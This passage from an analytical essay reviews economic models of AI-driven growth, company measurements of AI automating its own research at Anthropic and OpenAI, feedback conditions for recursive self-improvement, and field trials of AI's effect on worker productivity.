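Growth in the faster version is high by ordinary standards, though Jones and Tonetti call even this version "notably slow". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that it reaches 13 per cent by 2040, which is within the range that Dario Amodei forecasts. The post's author expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. So a model with strong bottlenecks can produce double-digit growth within 14 years if the rest of the economy starts to behave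 like computing. Jones and Tonetti do not estimate how likely that is.

Coey objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits are largest. This is a strong point, since a bottleneck takes a growing share of spending and whoever removes it can charge a great deal. But companies had the same incentive throughout the past century, as nursing and teaching grew steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and nobody found a way to automate most of either. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" as a separate input that companies can increase quickly. This would change the result only if digital workers could do the tasks that now hold growth back.

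A related reply is that firms will avoid the weak links by reorganising production around machines. A video-rental shop with a faster computer still needed customers to drive there and back, but film streaming eliminated the drive. Anyone who had studied rental shops would have concluded that computing could not substitute for driving. Jones and Tonetti account for such changes by treating them as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor. Their estimates therefore include 70 years of reorganisation, much of it as drastic as streaming. This reply holds only if firms reorganise faster than they did in those years, which they might do if AI also planned the reorganisation.

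### Jones's essay on two per cent growth

Jones presented the argument to a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026). He says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that it will speed up growth. But American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electric light, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that long-run rate. People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the early 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less.

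The long record is suggestive but not decisive, because the inventions it covers all left a great deal of work to people. A technology that leaves them very little may affect growth differently.

As Conversable Economist reports, Jones also gives illustrative calculations. Software accounts for only about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would provide a limited boost. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent.

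That is much less than the table above shows for half of all spending, where even an elasticity of zero doubles output. The displaced workers probably explain the difference. If they add nothing to the remaining physical work, an elasticity of 0.2 gives exactly 19 per cent. If they all moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 140 per cent at the same elasticity. What former office workers do next may therefore matter more than how capable the AI is. Few accountants can become electricians in a year, so the lower figure is a better guide to the short run than to the long run.

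### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and three co-authors wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They describe what would follow from three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. Each set specifies how much of today's paid work AI could affect by 2030, how much of that work firms use AI for, and how much it lowers the cost.

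| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60 per cent of income, AI does 12 per cent of the work, and the saving is 0.45 in logarithmic terms, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. This is Acemoglu's calculation with bigger numbers. Most of the remaining 5 points of GDP come from extra capital. AI needs data centres, so the return on capital rises and investors supply about 14 per cent more of it. Korinek and colleagues admit that they assume a larger increase in capital than five years of saving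 at historical rates would allow. They justify it by noting that companies can finance computing equipment worldwide and build it in a year or two.

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. This growth comes from rapidly automating cognitive work, which could not sustain it for long. Cognitive occupations make up 62 per cent of American employment and so about 37 per cent of spending. If all their work became free, the formula gives output about two and a half times as high, before any extra capital. An economy growing at 15 per cent a year would reach that level in less than seven years.

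Press coverage made the extreme scenario sound more extreme than it is. Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* describes AI as doing virtually all tasks autonomously. In the paper, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and does 90 per cent of that share without a person. Jack Clark told officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a figure from this scenario. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) gives the rise as almost 50 per cent, but that is relative to today's economy, which would grow somewhat without AI. In the same lecture, Clark spoke of growing evidence of a "singularity", which the model behind his $44 trillion figure cannot produce.

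AI has very little effect on research in the model because the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research in any given year, so AI increases research only by increasing GDP. Korinek and colleagues also use the estimate from Bloom and his co-authors of how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and eventually 10 per cent higher.

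New ideas in the model also don't make AI better at automating work. The assumed cost savings have to include any self-improvement by AI from the start. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their research effect "likely a lower bound". Korinek also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which automated software research leads to a singularity within six years. The two papers give such different answers mainly because only the 2026 paper includes the feedback loops.

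The model does not include advances in robotics either, which is largely why it stops in 2030. According to Yeni Şafak, Elon Musk replied that growth will reach 15 per cent once companies mass-produce humanoid robots.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth models can produce an explosion, but they list five conditions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years:

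1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively.

**Fast automation.** After fifteen years, growth of 10 per cent a year leaves output 3.1 times as high as the ordinary 2 per cent would. For AI to supply the difference with an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra capital, it would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that make up 43 per cent of spending, a larger share than all cognitive work in the United States. Double-digit growth for that long therefore needs either an enormous investment boom or machines that do physical work.

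A shorter burst of growth needs much less automation. If a fifth of spending became free in three years instead of 15, growth would be 16 per cent a year over those three years. Weak links limit how much richer a country gets from a given amount of automation, but not how quickly it gets there. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that rapid partial automation could cause a surge even with serious bottlenecks, and Potlogea and Ho's simulations show the same thing.

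Musk's answer to the problem of physical work is a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each producing five times as much as a person, according to NDTV Profit. That would mean building an average of 100 million robots a year, more than the number of vehicles all the world's carmakers build. Jones also thinks robots would remove the bottleneck. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), he said AI could help design them and this might take "maybe a decade of iteration". He and Musk disagree much more about the schedule than about the economics.

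GDP growth is the average of each industry's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If automated industries receive a fifth of all spending and the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the automated industries have to grow by 42 per cent a year to bring total growth to 10 per cent. If their share falls to a fiftieth, they have to grow by about 400 per cent. Their share will probably fall, if history is a guide. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* notes that agriculture employed 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now.

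Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and other work in which customers partly pay for the human being. In experiments he ran with Graelin Mandel, people would pay extra for something others could not have, but this premium fell by half when a machine had made it. This is good evidence about luxury goods, but it is rather weak for services such as accounting, where few customers are paying for human contact. Spending could also stay high if AI created new products that people badly wanted. Clark concedes that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would require new industries.

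If machines replace workers, wages may not grow enough for workers to buy what the machines produce. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, total wages are about the same as they would have been without AI, because they make up only 45 per cent of an economy that is a third larger. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income than workers do. The model assumes that firms can sell everything they make, so it doesn't cover the case where those savings aren't invested.

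Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, finds in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that fast growth can reduce the profits that were supposed to pay for it. Automation on a huge scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment, because the economy would be building so many machines. Consumer spending would make up a smaller share, and AI innovation could then earn too little to continue.

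How much weak consumer demand would limit growth depends on whether the consumer market shrinks in absolute terms or only as a share of output. If consumption fell from two-thirds of output to one-third while output tripled, companies would still sell one and a half times as much to consumers. They could also sell to one another for years, as chip makers now sell to data-centre owners. But investors build factories because they expect somebody to buy the final product eventually, so a loss of confidence could easily stop a boom in which machines mostly make more machines. I expect weak demand is more likely to interrupt very fast growth than to prevent it.

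The condition on cyberattacks is the easiest to satisfy. To lower growth by one percentage point every year, attacks would have to cost the United States about $300 billion in lost production in the first year, twice that in the second, and so on. If the damage stayed constant, it would lower growth only in the first year. Attacks could do more harm indirectly, by making hospitals or banks afraid to give AI systems access to anything important.

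**Automated research.** A long period of double-digit growth probably needs faster technological progress, because the gain from automating today's tasks runs out, but a few years of such growth may not. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, which Moll and Imas cite, growth reaches 15 per cent even though faster research adds well under 1 per cent to productivity. Their claim that all five conditions must hold is therefore too strong for a short burst of growth.

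The conditions also depend on one another. AI that could do most research would probably help design better robots and defences against cyberattacks, so multiplying separate probabilities for the five conditions would be a mistake. If research has weak links of its own, such as slow experiments, several conditions could fail at once.

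## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Whether a growth model produces explosive growth depends largely on how much AI speeds up research, and until recently economists had to assume a value for that speedup. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does, and a few outsiders tested AI systems on research problems. Most of the evidence still comes from companies measuring themselves.

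For an intelligence explosion to happen, AI has to make research as a whole go faster, not just do research tasks. The faster research then has to produce an AI that is better by enough to speed up the next round. Suppose a company takes 12 months to make one improvement, and each further improvement takes 50 per cent more work. If every new AI makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last one did, the second improvement takes nearly 14 months and the third 16, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time. If every new AI doubles the speed of research, the second improvement takes 9 months and the third less than 7.

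*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. Two researchers at METR (2026) point out that other people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether it has begun.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and are attributed to Claude in its records. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

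The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that nobody knows how to convert that share into a gain in productivity. Engineers who dictate to an AI the code they would otherwise have typed greatly increase the share without producing much more.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,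 which covers earlier models, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it.

In September Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI takes no part in the work, and at level 5 it works with no human involved. At level 3 it does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. (The Business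 Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* dates the 1 per cent to March.)

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and says in its September post that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't yet check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it with access comparable to its employees'.

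Even an accurate index would not measure how fast research goes. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with most of the rest, so the gain could be larger, but the work left to people still limits it. For example, Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

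### Set tasks and open questions

Claude's most striking result is on a task with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much that code can be improved.

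METR ran a similar test on code that people had already improved many times. NanoGPT is a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible, and The Decoder counts 82 successive improvements that made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very uncertainly, that a further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. The agents found some savings cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. The robot saves the human pickers real work at first, but after that, more hours of robot time add very little.

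Claude has also done well on a more open-ended problem. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find out how well a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and how to score it. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

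It is harder to test how well a model chooses the next step when it has no score to aim at. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when one of their researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had proposed the better step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, chosen because the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but by this evidence it is still well below that of a researcher who is choosing well.

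The best independent test supports the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

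Two papers are a very small sample, an author may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, the contrast with Anthropic's supervision project is informative, because the agents in that project could check a score after every experiment to see whether they were making progress. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score and had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer, as researchers usually do.

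### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals and did the measuring itself.

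OpenAI's staff use AI far more than they did. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. By then, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can run for hours on an idea that a good researcher would drop in minutes.

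OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had far more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to AI. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced.

The most useful data measure how often agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for several task lengths. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The data can't fully settle the disagreement, because researchers may assign harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. It is clearer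 that agents still need supervision. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents are useful but can't run a laboratory unattended.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the acceleration is real enough to be dangerous. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that at about the same time he urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. On 28 September he published a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion with neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

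The list of names matters because Hinton and Bengio have no product to promote and Pachocki sees unreleased systems. The date is much weaker evidence, because projects of several months are far longer than any task METR can reliably measure.

### How strong the feedback is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no more researchers or chips. They try to calculate whether AI already improves AI research enough for this to happen.

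They trace how a better training algorithm affects the search for the next one. It may make the next improvement harder to find. It also produces a more capable AI, which helps with the search; this is their "core feedback loop". Finally, a more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave the money out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly. The condition for the rest is:

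return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has grown about threefold a year, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes about a third as much computing as the year before. Research effort, measured by staff and computing for experiments, has also grown about threefold a year. The return is therefore about 1, and companies have had to triple their research effort each year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

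Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, judging by how the index has risen with the computing used in training. An AI that is 7 points better would therefore have to triple research effort by itself, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent for each point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured the effect per point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only 1.9, and the company would still have to hire people or buy chips to stop progress from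 slowing.

The 9 per cent could easily be too high, because staff probably overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts salaries at a third of the cost of training AI models. At that share, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent per point.

The estimate could also be too low for the present, because it is an average over more than a year. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again, the recent effect would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company is unlikely to use scarce chips on something that doesn't help.

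The threshold is also uncertain. The table shows it recalculated for each of four estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | initial training, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | initial training | 15% |
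| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 7% |

If algorithms improved tenfold a year, an effect of 9 per cent would already be enough. But a tenfold rate fits the other data badly, and a threefold rate fits much better. Tenfold improvement would by itself add about 15 points a year to the index, which is the entire rise Epoch has observed. That would mean that training computing, which had been growing four- or fivefold a year, had contributed nothing.

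The paper's two METR authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Benjamin Todd reaches a similar view less formally in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. The Epoch index has followed a nearly straight line since 2024, which supports both views.

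### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company that came up with ideas a hundred times as fast would gain little if it had to test them all on the same chips.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing for AI research is scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing that researchers used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models expanded to use about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so the researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

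How much this slows research depends on whether smarter researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Progress makes tests cheaper if results from a small model reliably predict what will happen in a large one, but if only a large test will do, tests become more expensive with each generation of models.

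There is good evidence that past gains depended on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of algorithms, *T* is training computing and capability is:

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company buys more chips. A large number of automated researchers could therefore make important discoveries that nobody has the computing power to use.

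The reply is that companies developed algorithms for large runs because they were buying more chips every year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed number of chips, but an AI told to improve itself without more hardware would look for them. University laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do so to some extent. There is plenty of precedent for savings. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years. Better algorithms can also reduce the computation needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, although the NanoGPT results suggest that extra agents soon run out of easy discoveries.

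The reply shows that a shortage of chips need not stop an acceleration, but it leaves open whether the savings would come fast enough, because the 700-fold gain came while companies were also running ever larger experiments. A company short of chips could buy more, but that takes money, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

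### An acceleration confined to the laboratory

AI progress may also accelerate in some kinds of work but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. The core feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities to improve. A computer can usually check the results of narrow work, as in programming and much of mathematics, so an AI can practise it millions of times without waiting for a person. Broad abilities may depend on data that are slow to collect, such as records of how skilled people handle difficult customers or patients.

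Even the narrow acceleration could stop. Suppose that training uses two procedures that need equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that procedure needs almost no computing, training is about twice as efficient as before, and improving the procedure further gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring startling results in mathematics while hospitals and building sites changed little. The progress could still spread, for example if an AI working on narrow problems discovered how to learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples. Anthropic, which considers fully automated AI research plausible, grants that achieving it would not imply an immediate change in industrial production.

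## Experiments and company data on productivity

Since 2023, economists have run trials in some firms that use AI but do not build it, and have studied the records of others. The productivity gains they find are usually large for a single task, smaller for a worker's whole job, and smaller still for the products that reach customers.

### Trials from 2023 to 2025

The most-quoted result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool for code, finished 55.8 per cent faster. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, points out that only 95 developers took part and that every later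 study of a broader group found a smaller gain.

Even if the figure were right for all coding, it would overstate the gain for a whole job. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code, saving 55.8 per cent of that time frees 19 per cent of the week. If all the saved time goes into equally useful work, output rises by 23 per cent.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of about that size in ordinary office conditions. It combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks a week, though the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Many of those offered the tool ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5 per cent only after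 two reminders about five months later. If 42.5 per cent of a department gains 26 per cent, the department as a whole gains about 11 per cent.

Research on customer support has found similar results. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. With its help, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30 per cent, while the most skilled worked only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which agents also got through chats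 faster, including the later stages, when they no longer had the assistant.

### METR's trial and its sequel

By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI slowed programmers down. The team at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, each about two hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

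The programmers in the trial had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. AI actually slowed the programmers down. That result provides little evidence about AI in 2026, because the sample was small, the programmers knew their code unusually well, and the AI models are long out of date. The programmers' error about their own speed is more important, because much of the evidence on productivity still consists of people's own estimates.

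METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate the gain, because the programmers and tasks that AI would help most tended to stay out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Microsoft had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when it ended its trial early because programmers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too.

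A trial of this kind needs people willing to work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. That is only weak evidence that AI has become useful, because the programmers in the first trial also thought it was helping them.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference comes from work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A researcher might, for example, have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, for a project that hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group, so even the lower figures are probably too high.

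### What a trial leaves out

A trial compares people who have AI with people who do not, while almost everything else in the firm stays the same. The effect on the whole economy depends first on how much of the economy does the kind of work tested. Customer-service representatives make up about 2 per cent of American workers. If all of them became 15 per cent more productive, the result would be a one-time increase in national output of about 0.3 per cent.

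Even that small gain depends on what happens to the time saved. If customers have no more problems than before, the firm can handle them with 13 per cent fewer agents, and national output rises only if the agents it no longer needs find other productive work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not design their study of one firm to measure the effect on total employment or wages. Some gains also come at a competitor's expense. A company that writes better advertisements with AI may take customers from a rival without adding much to national output.

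The productivity gain from AI could be larger than a trial measures. A trial usually ends within months, before the firm has reorganised its work, and it tests AI as it was when the trial began. It also can't measure the value of products that nobody has invented yet.

### From code to products

Programmers save nearly every step of their work on shared websites, so economists can measure AI's effect at each stage, from the first line of code to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compares each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

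| Stage of work | Output with all AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rise by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The number of lines is the least informative measure, because AI can write many lines for a job that needs few. People still do much of the work between a commit and a release, such as checking changes and deciding when a product is ready. A 30 per cent rise in releases is still impressive, since American productivity ordinarily takes about 15 years to grow that much.

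Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, with sharp increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps, measured by downloads or ratings in their first three months, had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more useful.

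Demirer and colleagues use the pattern in the table to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. That is half the value Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole American economy, so it implies that weak links limit output more. It is one of the few estimates based on AI itself. But the stages of making software depend on one another unusually closely, and the outputs of different industries may be easier to substitute for one another.

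### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted before the order.

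The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising, roughly doubling after nine months. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 46 per cent, which compares developers only with co-workers in the same month. Two other methods give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, though they may attribute some of the growth AI caused to the passage of time.

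Engineers knew the target, but they do not seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The rate at which engineers had to undo changes did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss faults that take months to appear.

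Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The higher figure is about $10,000 a year, which is cheap compared with a programmer's salary and worth paying if the extra work is useful. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it had enthusiastic managers, no limit on AI spending and a lot of new code.

### Adoption and profits

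Most companies are far from that best case. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from the year before. Profit is an imperfect test of productivity, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers. Still, if AI were already transforming most firms, we would expect more of them to report an effect on profit.

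The US Census Bureau has the longest regular series on how many firms use AI. It first asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by autumn 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. The new question also counts firms such as a bakery that uses AI only to write e-mails, so the jump doesn't mean that adoption nearly doubled within weeks. Under the new question, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026).

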